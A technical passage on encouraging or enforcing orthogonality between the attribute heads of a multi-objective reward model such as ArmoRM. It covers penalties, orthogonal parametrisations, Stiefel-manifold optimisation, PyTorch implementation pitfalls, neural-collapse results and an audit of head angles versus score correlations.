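One gradient step on the penalty alone, with a step size of 0.05, changes the heads to $(0.928, -0.096)$ and $(0.48, 0.8)$. Their inner product is 0.369 and each has squared length 0.870, so their cosine is about 0.42. The next two steps reduce it to 0.30 and then 0.20.

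Both heads also got shorter, from 1 to 0.93, although they started at the right length. The step subtracts part of each head from the other, and because the heads point partly in the same direction, this shortens both. Later steps restore the length. The exact gradient of the squared-cosine penalty is perpendicular to the weight vector, so it rotates the vector with almost no change in length. Rodríguez and colleagues use a simplified gradient without this property, and in their first experiments they reset the weights to their old lengths after each step.

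The absolute inner product, by contrast, has a gradient with respect to $w_1$ of $w_2$ or $-w_2$, depending on the sign of the inner product, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the heads approach right angles. With a fixed step size, the cosine eventually overshoots zero and oscillates around it. The oscillations shrink if the learning rate decays.

### Ways it can go wrong

**Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the heads instead of turning them.** The absolute inner product falls when either weight vector gets shorter, even if the angle between them stays the same. If the backbone trains too, halving both weight vectors and doubling the features cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the scores. *ODIN* describes an extreme case in which setting the quality head to zero minimises both the paper's orthogonality loss and its length loss. To prevent this, it uses weight normalisation,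 which writes each head as $w = g\,v/\lVert v \rVert$ to separate the length $g$ from the direction. This only helps if $g$ is fixed or left out of the penalty, since otherwise training can shrink $g$.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), the paper on the BigGAN image generator, removes the diagonal from the soft constraint to reduce cosine similarity without constraining the vectors' lengths. This variant has the same weakness, because it penalizes inner products rather than cosines, so shortening the vectors also reduces the penalty.

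**The soft constraint pushes each head's length toward 1.** It prevents the collapse by giving a head of length zero a penalty of 1, but it also penalizes every other length except 1. On a frozen backbone, a head's length determines how widely its scores spread. If the features have a standard deviation of 5 along the head's direction and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the head needs a length of about 0.05 to match the ratings' spread. The penalty is then $(0.0025 - 1)^2 \approx 0.995$, almost as large as for a head of length zero. Developers can avoid this by multiplying each head's score by a learned positive scale that the penalty doesn't include. This changes neither the angles between heads nor the correlations between their scores.

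**Copying the formula can switch SRIP off.** Bansal and colleagues store vectors as columns and write $W^\top W$, whereas reward heads are usually rows. For the soft constraint the mix-up is harmless, because

$$\lVert W^\top W - I_d \rVert_F^2 = \lVert WW^\top - I_k \rVert_F^2 + (d - k),$$

and a constant has no gradient. For SRIP it isn't. With 19 rows and 4,096 columns, $W^\top W$ has at least 4,077 eigenvalues equal to zero, so the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W^\top W - I$ is never below 1. The gradient is zero unless some squared singular value exceeds 2, and the heads can be well short of orthogonal without that happening.

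**The strength needs tuning.** Suppose the training loss on its own favours a cosine $c_0$ and rises as $a(c - c_0)^2$ on either side. Adding $\lambda c^2$ moves the minimum to

$$c = \frac{a}{a + \lambda}\,c_0 .$$

With $c_0 = 0.6$, the cosine is 0.3 at $\lambda = a$ and 0.06 at $\lambda = 9a$. The value of $a$ depends on the data, so it isn't known in advance, and it may be close to zero if the backbone can adjust to compensate for the constraint. *ODIN* uses $\lambda = 1$, Bansal and colleagues start at 0.1 to 0.2, and BigGAN uses 0.0001, but these values apply to different penalties on matrices of different sizes, so they don't help much in choosing $\lambda$. Plain gradient descent on the soft constraint becomes unstable near the minimum if the step size times $\lambda$ exceeds 1/4, which limits how large $\lambda$ can be.

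The right criterion for tuning $\lambda$ is also unclear. In the image-classification papers, researchers could pick the $\lambda$ with the lowest test or validation error. Doing the same for a reward model might lead to a $\lambda$ near zero, especially if the labels are correlated and orthogonality reduces accuracy. Picking the $\lambda$ with the lowest cosine would favour ever larger values. Neither the error nor the cosine measures the correlation between the heads' scores, so developers would have to track that separately.

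**The result is only nearly orthogonal.** In the formula above, $c$ reaches zero only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. *OrthoReg* (2026), which penalises overlap between the neural and symbolic parts of a hybrid model, proves a similar result for its squared penalty. (It is unrelated to the method of the same name by Rodríguez and colleagues.) In theory, the absolute penalty is an exception, because replacing $\lambda c^2$ with $\lambda \lvert c \rvert$ puts the minimum at exactly zero once $\lambda \geq 2a c_0$. In practice, the bouncing described above keeps $c$ from settling there.

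The heads may not need to be exactly orthogonal. *NMF-FFB* (2025), on a form of matrix factorisation, penalises squared off-diagonal inner products. In simulations at $\lambda = 100$, this keeps the largest cosine below 0.03. On real data, its prediction error is the same to three decimal places for $\lambda$ = 1, 10 and 100. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of around 0.016, so randomly initialised reward heads start out almost orthogonal, and the penalty mainly stops them from becoming more aligned during training.

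### The cost of computing it

For $k = 19$ and $d = 4096$, computing $WW^\top$ takes $19^2 \times 4096$, or about 1.5 million, multiply-adds, and multiplying by $W$ to get the gradient takes another 1.5 million. A forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter backbone takes roughly 8 billion multiply-adds per token, so the penalty requires about 0.04% as much computation as processing one token, and less than a millionth as much as processing a 500-token response. Each training step computes the penalty only once, however many responses it processes.

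SRIP takes about the same amount of compute. Bansal and colleagues avoid a slow eigenvalue calculation by using two rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and measures how fast it grows. The exact calculation is trivial for a 19 × 19 matrix. They also rejected exact orthogonality constraints, partly because repeated singular value decompositions take a lot of compute, but that is not a concern for 19 heads either.

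On a frozen backbone, an orthogonality penalty complicates fitting the heads more than the added arithmetic suggests. Without the penalty, developers could fit ArmoRM's 19 heads as separate linear regressions. The penalty contains products of different heads, so developers have to fit them jointly by an iterative method.

Rodríguez and colleagues say they penalise weights rather than activations partly because this adds little overhead. For a 110-layer image network with batches of 128, they count $3.4 \times 10^8$ operations for their penalty and $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ for DeCov, a method that penalises correlated activations. For reward heads, penalising activations takes less computation than penalising weights. The activations are just 19 scores per response, and computing their covariance over 128 responses takes about 46,000 multiply-adds, compared with 1.5 million for $WW^\top$. However,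 a covariance estimated from 128 responses is noisy.

### Results in image classifiers

Orthogonality penalties were developed mainly for convolutional image networks, to make training more stable and filters less redundant. *Neural Photo Editing with Introspective Adversarial Networks* (Brock, Lim and colleagues, 2016) proposed penalising $\lvert WW^\top - I \rvert$ for each bank of filters. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves a vector's length, so signals are less likely to vanish or explode as they pass through many layers. This reason doesn't apply to reward heads, because no layers come after them.

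Brock and colleagues trained 40-layer networks for 50 epochs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The penalty reduced the error from 26.71% to 26.46%. It reduced validation error more on CelebA, from 6.55% to 4.22%, where a network predicts several yes-or-no attributes of a face. Predicting several attributes at once is fairly close to what a reward model does, but they applied the penalty to the filters and reported error rates, not correlations between the predicted attributes.

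Rodríguez and colleagues tested a version that penalises only positive cosines, on the grounds that negatively correlated features can be useful. It replaces $\cos^2$ with $\log(1 + e^{10(\cos - 1)})$, which is close to zero for angles of 90 degrees or more. On handwritten digits, it gave a lower error than penalising both signs. On a wide residual network, error fell from 3.89% to 3.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.85% to 18.56% on CIFAR-100. For reward heads, this version would be weak except against near-duplicates, since its slope is 2.7 at a cosine of 0.9 but only 0.18 at 0.6.

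Bansal and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their CIFAR-100 error rates, in percent, were:

| Penalty | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.42 | 20.50 | 18.53 |
| Soft constraint | 25.01 | 18.56 | 17.59 |
| Double soft constraint | 25.83 | 18.21 | 19.78 |
| Mutual coherence | 25.43 | 18.90 | 17.62 |
| SRIP | 25.14 | 18.19 | 16.99 |

SRIP also lowered top-5 error on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, from 9.84% to 8.32% for one 34-layer network, but only from 7.02% to 6.87% for a 50-layer one.

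The smaller differences in the table may be unreliable. Bansal and colleagues treat the double soft constraint, $\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2 + \lVert WW^\top - I \rVert_F^2$, as a distinct penalty and explain its poor results by its effect on the rows of $W$. But by the identity given earlier, its two halves differ only by a constant, so it is the soft constraint with $\lambda$ doubled. On ResNeXt, error was 17.59% with the soft constraint and 19.78% with the double version, a difference more than twice the soft constraint's gain over no penalty. Either the results are very sensitive to $\lambda$ or they vary a lot between runs. When Bansal and colleagues repeated one SRIP experiment from three random starting points, accuracy varied by less than 0.03 points, which makes sensitivity to $\lambda$ the more likely explanation.

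They also got their best results by reducing $\lambda$ in stages and setting it to zero after 120 epochs, out of 200 or 300 depending on the network. Without this schedule, the Wide ResNet's error with SRIP was 0.90 points higher on CIFAR-100. They found that the penalty helped early in training but sometimes hurt slightly near the end, and that using it with ordinary weight decay throughout training reduced accuracy. Switching the penalty off is fine if orthogonality is only meant to help training, but a developer who wants the finished heads to be orthogonal needs to keep it on until the end.

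Nearly all of these experiments constrain hidden layers. *TAOTF* (2022) notes that existing methods apply orthogonality only to convolutional or self-attention layers. A partial exception is a small digit classifier for which Rodríguez and colleagues compared penalising only the convolutional layers with penalising every layer, apparently including the 10 outputs. Error was 0.75% in both cases. With dropout (randomly switching off units in training), it was 0.69% with only the convolutional layers penalised and 0.66% with every layer penalised, a difference within the reported spread of 0.03. Penalising every layer also included a 512-unit hidden layer, so the difference can't be attributed to the outputs.

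### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use the same penalties in language models, often in sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the inner products between dictionary directions to make them almost orthogonal. They can't all be exactly orthogonal, because the dictionary has many more directions than the activations have dimensions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between the vector that detects one feature and the vector that writes another, and reports far fewer unused features.

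*C²R* (2026) compares a penalty on weights with one on activations. An earlier method, OrtSAE, penalises similar dictionary directions uniformly. *C²R* scales its penalty by how strongly the features activate, and uses cosine similarity only to choose which pairs to penalise. Adding this penalty to OrtSAE gave further improvements, so OrtSAE's penalty on weights had evidently left some redundancy.

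Mixture-of-experts models are a closer parallel to reward heads. They contain several versions of a layer, called experts, and a router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the hidden state with the router's vector for that expert. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) reports that orthogonality between the router's vectors is only weakly correlated with how specialised the experts are, and suggests that enforcing it may not be critical in pre-training. It attributes this to the loose connection between router and experts, which has no equivalent in a reward model.

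Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts*, applied an orthogonality penalty to the experts' weights in a model of about 130 million parameters. Kim measured overlap as the average squared cosine, both between the experts' weights and between their outputs on real text. Without the penalty, the overlap was 0.0005 for weights and 0.57 for outputs. Across seven penalty strengths, the overlap between outputs stayed near 0.57 and did not correlate significantly with the overlap between weights.

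Kim's other main result is that the penalty *increased* the overlap between weights, to 0.0012 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.0028 at $\lambda = 0.2$, even though the penalty is proportional to that overlap. Kim suggests that the penalty interfered with normal training, but an implementation error could also explain the increase. Either way, the experiment can't show what happens to outputs when a penalty succeeds in making weights more orthogonal. The large gap at baseline doesn't depend on the penalty working, and Kim gives two possible causes. One is the nonlinear functions inside each expert, which linear reward heads don't have. The other is that real inputs vary mostly along a few shared directions, which also applies to reward heads.

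## How can heads be made orthogonal by construction?

An orthogonal parametrisation guarantees that the heads' weight vectors are at right angles, whereas a penalty only encourages this. The optimiser updates a set of free parameters, and a formula converts them into a head matrix $W$ whose rows are always orthogonal. The cosines between rows are therefore zero at every training step, up to rounding error. This method has no penalty strength to tune, but the heads' scores can still correlate.

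### The set of allowed head matrices

The $k \times d$ matrices with orthonormal rows form a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold:

$$\mathrm{St} = \{\, W \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d} : WW^\top = I_k \,\}.$$

For a single head with three weights, the Stiefel manifold is the unit sphere. The sphere has two dimensions because the three weights must satisfy one equation, which sets the length of the weight vector to 1.

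For 19 heads in 4,096 dimensions, $W$ has 77,824 entries. The condition $WW^\top = I$ fixes 19 lengths and 171 inner products, so the matrices that satisfy it form a manifold of $77{,}824 - 190 = 77{,}634$ dimensions. *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba, 2026) gives the general count for $k$ heads in $d$ dimensions as $k(k-1)/2 + k(d-k)$, which is $171 + 77{,}463$ here. Moving along the first 171 dimensions rotates the heads within their own span, and moving along the rest tilts that span into the other 4,077 directions.

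The constraint removes only 0.24% of the dimensions, but with a frozen backbone, the heads may need those dimensions to fit correlated labels.

### Gram–Schmidt and QR

Take any matrix $V$ with linearly independent rows $v_1, \dots, v_k$. The Gram–Schmidt procedure goes through the rows in order, subtracts from each one its overlap with the heads already finished, and rescales what is left to length 1:

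$$u_i = v_i - \sum_{j<i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\,w_j, \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i}{\lVert u_i \rVert}.$$

Suppose three vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6 with each other: $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $v_3 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.742)$.

1. The first head is $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$.
2. Since $v_2 \cdot w_1 = 0.6$, subtracting $0.6\,w_1$ leaves $(0, 0.8, 0)$, and rescaling gives $w_2 = (0, 1, 0)$.
3. Subtracting $0.6\,w_1$ and $0.3\,w_2$ from $v_3$ leaves $(0, 0, 0.742)$, so $w_3 = (0, 0, 1)$.

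The first head hasn't moved, the second has turned by 37 degrees and the third by 42. In the opposite order, the third would not have moved and the first would have turned by 42. A developer who orthogonalises trained heads this way therefore chooses which attribute to preserve. If helpfulness comes before correctness, the correctness head keeps only the part of its direction that is orthogonal to the helpfulness head.

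The order matters less when the formula is part of training. Setting $V$ to any orthonormal matrix returns that matrix, so the lowest achievable loss doesn't depend on the order. The order still affects the path training takes, because $w_1$ appears in the formula for every later head, so their errors contribute to the gradient of $v_1$.

For 19 heads, the procedure takes about 1.4 million multiply-adds, roughly as many as computing $WW^\top$ for a penalty. When rows are nearly parallel, the subtraction leaves a tiny remainder, and rescaling it magnifies its rounding errors. Numerical libraries usually compute the equivalent QR decomposition with reflections, which is more stable.

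### Products of reflections

A Householder reflection flips space across the hyperplane perpendicular to a vector $u$:

$$H(u) = I - \frac{2uu^\top}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so a product of them does too. *Efficient Orthogonal Parametrisation of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Householder Reflections* (Mhammedi, Hellicar and colleagues, 2016) used such products to keep a network's transition matrix orthogonal, with the entries of the vectors $u$ as free parameters. To build 19 heads, multiply $H(u_1)H(u_2)\cdots H(u_{19})$ and take the first 19 columns. The first $i-1$ entries of $u_i$ are zero, which leaves 77,653 free numbers. Changing the length of a vector doesn't change its reflection, so only 77,634 of these numbers are independent, which is the number needed to specify 19 orthonormal heads.

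Mhammedi and colleagues write the product compactly as $I - UT^{-1}U^\top$, where $U$ contains the reflection vectors and $T$ is a triangular matrix, here 19 × 19. Building the heads takes about 1.5 million multiply-adds. Rounding does little harm because each factor is a reflection for any nonzero $u$, but the formula fails if some $u$ shrinks to zero.

This construction favours the early heads in the same way as Gram–Schmidt. The vectors $u_2, \dots, u_{19}$ all have a zero in their first entry, so their reflections don't affect the first head, which depends only on $u_1$. The last head depends on all 19 vectors.

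### The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential

Two other constructions start from a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning one with $A^\top = -A$. Its entries above the diagonal are free and determine the rest. Either of these formulas turns it into an orthogonal matrix:

$$Q_{\text{Cayley}} = \big(I + \tfrac{1}{2}A\big)\big(I - \tfrac{1}{2}A\big)^{-1}, \qquad Q_{\exp} = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \cdots$$

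In two dimensions, $A$ has one free number $a$. The exponential rotates the plane by $a$ radians. The Cayley transform rotates it by $2\arctan(a/2)$, which is 90 degrees at $a = 2$ and 169 degrees at $a = 20$, but never reaches 180. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, point out that if the best matrix reverses some direction exactly, the Cayley parameters grow towards infinity. They think this is probably why a Cayley-based network trained unstably in their experiments. With the Cayley transform, no reward head can end up pointing exactly opposite to where it started.

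To compute the exponential accurately, Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio halve $A$ repeatedly until it is small, approximate the exponential of the halved matrix with a ratio of polynomials, and square the result once for each halving. The Cayley transform is the simplest such approximation, applied without halving. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio also recommend a learning rate for the orthogonal parameters ten times that of the other parameters, which worked well in their experiments.

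Both formulas treat the heads alike, since renumbering the heads only renumbers rows and columns of $A$. However, $A$ is 4,096 × 4,096 even if only 19 columns of the result become heads. Solving the Cayley equations at that size takes about 92 billion multiply-adds, as many as an 8-billion-parameter backbone needs for about 12 tokens. An exponential might take 700 billion, equivalent to about 90 tokens. Neither is prohibitive, because the heads are built only once per batch. In a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio noticed no slowdown. The extra computation matters more with a frozen backbone and saved features, where scoring a response takes only 77,824 multiply-adds. Even then, one can avoid it by working with much smaller matrices, because the $A$ needed for 19 heads has rank at most 38.

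### The polar factor and Newton–Schulz

The polar factor of $V$ is the orthonormal matrix closest to it, in the sense of the smallest total squared change to the entries:

$$W = (VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,V.$$

The result of symmetric orthogonalisation doesn't depend on the order of the heads. It turns each of the three vectors in the Gram–Schmidt example by 24 degrees, whereas Gram–Schmidt turns them by 0, 37 and 42 degrees. This makes it the natural choice for heads that are already trained, unless one attribute deserves priority. It takes about 3 million multiply-adds plus the inverse square root of a 19 × 19 matrix, and like Gram–Schmidt it is sensitive to nearly parallel rows.

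Newton–Schulz iteration reaches the same answer using only matrix products, which graphics processors do quickly. Starting from $X = V$, it repeats

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\big(3I - XX^\top\big)X = X - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(XX^\top - I\big)X .$$

The right-hand side is a gradient descent step on the soft constraint $\lVert XX^\top - I \rVert_F^2$ with a step size of 1/8. So this construction minimises the penalty on its own, almost to zero, before the heads produce any scores. For the heads $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, three steps reduce the cosine between them from 0.6 to 0.074, then 0.027, then 0.002.

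The iteration reliably converges to the polar factor only if the singular values of $V$ are between 0 and $\sqrt{3}$, so implementations first divide $V$ by a large enough number. If two heads are nearly parallel, the smallest singular value is close to zero and grows by only about 50% per step. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, speed up convergence by choosing a different polynomial at each step to minimise the worst-case error. In *Singular value soft-thresholding via the polar decomposition* (2026), a routine based on their method was about ten times faster than one based on singular value decomposition for matrices with 1,000 to 5,000 rows, but less accurate. With 19 heads, the exact calculation is already quick, so there is no reason to use a less accurate one.

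| Construction | Multiply-adds for 19 heads | Main numerical weakness | Treats heads alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt | 1.4 million | Nearly parallel rows | No |
| Householder | 1.5 million | Reflection vectors near zero | No |
| Cayley, full size | 92 billion | Cannot reverse a direction | Yes |
| Exponential, full size | About 700 billion | Different parameters can give the same heads | Yes |
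| Polar factor | 3 million | Nearly parallel rows | Yes |
| Newton–Schulz | 3 million per step | Slow for nearly parallel rows | Yes |

### Optimising on the manifold directly

One can also do without free parameters and update $W$ itself. Each step starts with the ordinary gradient $G$ of the loss and removes the part that would break the constraint:

$$G_{\text{tangent}} = G - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(GW^\top + WG^\top\big)W .$$

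Suppose the loss would move head 1 towards head 2 by $a$, and head 2 towards head 1 by $b$. The projection subtracts the average from both, leaving $(a-b)/2$ and $-(a-b)/2$, so the two heads rotate in the same direction by the same amount. If the labels are correlated and the loss would move both heads towards each other equally, the projection removes both movements.

A straight step still moves $W$ slightly off the curved surface, so a retraction maps it back. *An Inexact Riemannian Gradient Descent Algorithm on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) lists the exponential map, the polar factor, the Cayley transform and QR as the common retractions. These are the constructions above, applied to one small step at a time.

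Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 adapts Muon, an optimiser that replaces the running average of the gradients with its polar factor before taking a step. On the Stiefel manifold the step must also be tangent to the surface, which makes the best step harder to find. The AI company Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* proposed such a version, and *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) describes its practical forms as needing an inner loop at every step. Solonko and colleagues found an exact formula instead. With vectors stored as the columns of $X$ and a momentum matrix $M$, they form the skew-symmetric matrix $N = \tfrac{1}{2}(MX^\top - XM^\top)$. When $N$ is invertible, the best step is minus the polar factor of $N$, multiplied by $X$. (With 19 heads $N$ isn't invertible, but their general solution covers that case.)

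Other methods save time on the retraction. *Stiefel-AdamW* (2026) approximates the Cayley retraction with a few fixed-point iterations. "Landing" methods skip the retraction and let $W$ drift slightly off the manifold, adding a correction that pulls it back. This correction resembles the gradient of the soft penalty, but the rest of the step follows the manifold, so the loss doesn't keep the heads from being orthogonal as it does with the penalty. *A second-order method landing on the Stiefel manifold via Newton–Schulz iteration* (2026) adds curvature information to converge faster near the solution.

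The computational savings are tiny for reward heads. *Retraction-Free Optimization over the Stiefel Manifold for the LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Cayley retraction takes $4dr^2 + \tfrac{40}{3}r^3$ operations for $r$ vectors of dimension $d$, while its own method takes $2dr^2$. For 19 heads, that is about 6 million operations versus 3 million, and both are negligible compared with the backbone's computation. These methods are meant for much larger matrices inside a network, where the constraint may or may not help. In GPT-2 pretraining runs, *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* got its best results with a Stiefel constraint on the attention layers and a different constraint on the other layers. Training diverged when the two constraints were swapped.

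### Using an orthogonal parametrisation in practice

Most developers would use an existing implementation, such as PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*. It makes the rows of the weight matrix orthonormal for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 19 outputs. It uses Householder products by default because the matrix isn't square. According to the documentation, the exponential and Cayley maps often converge faster but are slower for very wide matrices like this one.

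By default, the function also stores a 4,096 × 4,096 base matrix and multiplies the heads by it. The matrix takes 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision, over 200 times as much as $W$, and the multiplication adds about 319 million multiply-adds. The idea of using a base comes from *Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* (2019). The exponential map distorts steps taken far from its starting point, so the paper's method moves that point, the base, to the current weights every so often. If the base moves after every step of plain gradient descent, the method becomes gradient descent on the manifold. Debian's *parametrizations.py*, a copy of the PyTorch 2.6 source, sets the base only when someone assigns a weight, so the base doesn't change during ordinary training. The code also uses QR to orthogonalise the initial weights. If those weights are trained heads, QR keeps the first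 head and changes the later ones.

Orthonormal heads all have length 1, so, as with the soft constraint, each head needs its own learned scale to match the spread of its ratings:

$$r_i = s_i\,(w_i \cdot h) + b_i, \qquad s_i > 0.$$

Any set of non-zero orthogonal heads can be written in this form, so the scales allow the heads to have any lengths, and only the 171 constraints on angles remain. Writing $s_i = e^{a_i}$ keeps the scales positive, which stops a head from changing sign unnoticed.

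A $d$-dimensional feature space allows at most $d$ orthogonal heads. A model with 19 heads is well within this limit at 4,096 dimensions, but would exceed it if developers first compressed the features to, say, 16. In that case, PyTorch makes the columns of the weight matrix orthonormal instead and gives no error, so the 19 heads are not orthogonal.

The squared entries of an orthonormal $W$ always sum to $k$, so penalising the size of $W$ has no effect. But optimisers apply weight decay to the stored parameters, and with the exponential or Cayley map this pulls the heads back towards the base. The base is usually the heads' random starting position, so there is no reason to favour it.

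Weight decay can be much more harmful with PyTorch's default Householder map. The PyTorch 2.6 source truncates a stored −1 to a whole number, then multiplies each head by the result. The stored number receives no gradient, but weight decay shrinks it to something like −0.99999, which truncates to zero. As the code is written, the head's weights and their gradients then become zero, so the head can't recover. A very small learning rate can hide the problem because rounding removes the change. The simple fix is to exclude these parameters from weight decay and apply it to the scales instead.

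### Output layers fixed in advance

If the backbone trains, the heads may not need to train at all. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, replaced the output layer of image classifiers with a random orthonormal matrix and never updated it. They normalised the feature vectors to length 1, multiplied all the outputs by one learned scale, and trained the rest of the network as usual. The validation accuracies, in percent, were:

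| Network | Dataset | Trained output layer | Fixed output layer | Share of parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 93.14 | 0.07 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73 | 77.67 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3 | 75.3 | 8.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.0 | 11.8 |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9 | 65.4 | 52.6 |

The comparison uses originally reported results, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. On CIFAR-10, the network with a trained output layer had a much lower training error but did no better on validation images. Hoffer and colleagues also suggest using a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. A program can generate it when needed instead of storing it, and multiplying by it takes only additions and sign changes.

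Language modelling was an exception. With a vocabulary of about 33,000 words, using a random orthogonal matrix for both the word vectors and the output layer gave poor results. Fixed vectors from word2vec, which places related words close together, did much better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 81.2. The fully trained model reached 74.1 with about nine times as many trainable parameters. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that orthogonal vectors make learning hard when classes are highly correlated.

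The savings are negligible for reward models, because 19 heads make up about 0.001% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Fixing random heads also makes no sense on a frozen backbone, because only scales and offsets would be left to learn.

### Classes exclude each other, attributes don't

Classifiers tend to arrive at a similar arrangement without being forced. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that when training continues long enough on balanced classes, the features of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means and the classifier's weight vectors then converge to the same shape, a simplex equiangular tight frame. This consists of $K$ vectors of equal length with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between every pair. Three of them point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. One can build a simplex from orthonormal vectors $q_1,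 \dots, q_K$ by subtracting their average from each and rescaling:

$$m_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}}\,\big(q_i - \bar q\big).$$

Several papers use the simplex as an output layer. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) fixes it in advance and reduces the feature dimension to the number of classes, which cut ResNet-18's memory use by over 20% without hurting generalisation. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) examines whether a trainable classifier is needed when some classes have far more examples than others. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) set the classifier at each step to the simplex nearest the current features, to try to speed up convergence.

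With suitable scales, a simplex layer and an orthonormal layer give identical predictions in a classifier. Subtracting $\bar q$ from every weight vector lowers every class's output by the same amount, $\bar q \cdot h$. This shift doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the outputs.

Reward heads trained by regression have no softmax, so the shift matters. The vectors of a simplex sum to zero, so the 19 scores would sum to the same constant for every response. A response could score above average on some attributes only by scoring below average on others. This trade-off suits classification when each image belongs to only one class. If the $K$ classes are equally common, the yes-or-no labels for any two of them have a correlation of exactly $-1/(K-1)$, which is also the cosine between any two vectors of the simplex. But a response can be helpful, correct and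 coherent at once, and HelpSteer2's ratings for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94.

*Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied an intermediate case, in which an image can have several labels. The mean features of images with one label still formed a simplex, and the mean for a combination of labels was a scaled average of the single-label means. Orthogonal heads could handle graded attributes in a similar way, since a feature vector can have a component along each of the 19 heads.

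*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* is closer to reward modelling because it studies models whose outputs are continuous and can rise together. Across six datasets on robot control, driving and age estimation, the features collapsed onto the span of the heads, and where there were several heads, the angles between them followed the label covariance. Neither happened without weight decay. The strongest label correlation was only −0.24, so the experiments don't show what happens at 0.94.

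The paper's theory does suggest one way fixed orthonormal heads could reduce excess correlation. In its idealised model, penalties on the features and weights multiply the scores along each principal component of the labels by $1 - \sqrt{c/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is the product of the two penalty strengths. For two labels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.94, the shared component has a variance of 1.94 and the component that distinguishes them has a variance of 0.06, so the penalties shrink the second proportionally much more. At $c = 0.01$ the scores correlate at 0.975, and once $c$ reaches 0.06 they are identical up to an added constant.

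If the heads are instead fixed at right angles with length 1, minimising the same loss over the features shrinks both components equally, and the correlation stays at 0.94. But at $c = 0.0001$ unconstrained heads also correlate at only 0.944, so fixing the heads helps only when regularisation is heavy.

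## Are the heads of a trained reward model already close to orthogonal?

ArmoRM's 19 heads seem to be much closer to orthogonal than to parallel, although its developers didn't constrain the angles between them. The heads are probably not as close to orthogonal as random vectors would be, and many of their scores still correlate strongly. Most of the evidence comes from one unreviewed audit, so its figures are provisional, but anyone can check the angles using the public weights.

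### The ArmoRM audit

The audit is a 2026 post titled *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, written for LessWrong, a forum that hosts a lot of AI safety research. LessWrong automatically rejected the post, citing its rule against work that a language model generated, co-wrote or edited. The rejection reflects a suspicion about the text and doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. The author says the results are real and has published the code on GitHub as *reward-basis-audit*, but the post has not been peer reviewed.

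The author used ArmoRM's heads to score the 1,600 responses in 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses. For each of the 171 pairs of heads, the author then computed the cosine between their weights and the Spearman correlation between their scores, which measures how similarly the two heads rank the responses.

| Measurement | Result |
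|---|---|
| Mean absolute score correlation | 0.454 |
| Pairs of heads with a score correlation above 0.7 in size | 25 of 171 |
| Score correlation, helpfulness and correctness | 0.943 |
| Score correlation, helpfulness and safety | 0.706 |
| "Orthogonality gap" of the head matrix | 0.038 |
| R² when regressing score correlation on weight cosine | 0.28 |

The paper considers two explanations for the correlated scores. The first is that the weight vectors have collapsed onto shared directions. Cleaner training data wouldn't fix this, because nothing in the training loss forces the vectors apart, so developers would need an orthogonality penalty or an orthogonal parametrisation. The second is that the vectors are already nearly orthogonal and the correlation comes from the features the heads take as input. The paper concludes from the small gap and the low R² that the second explanation is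 right and that the heads don't need redesigning.

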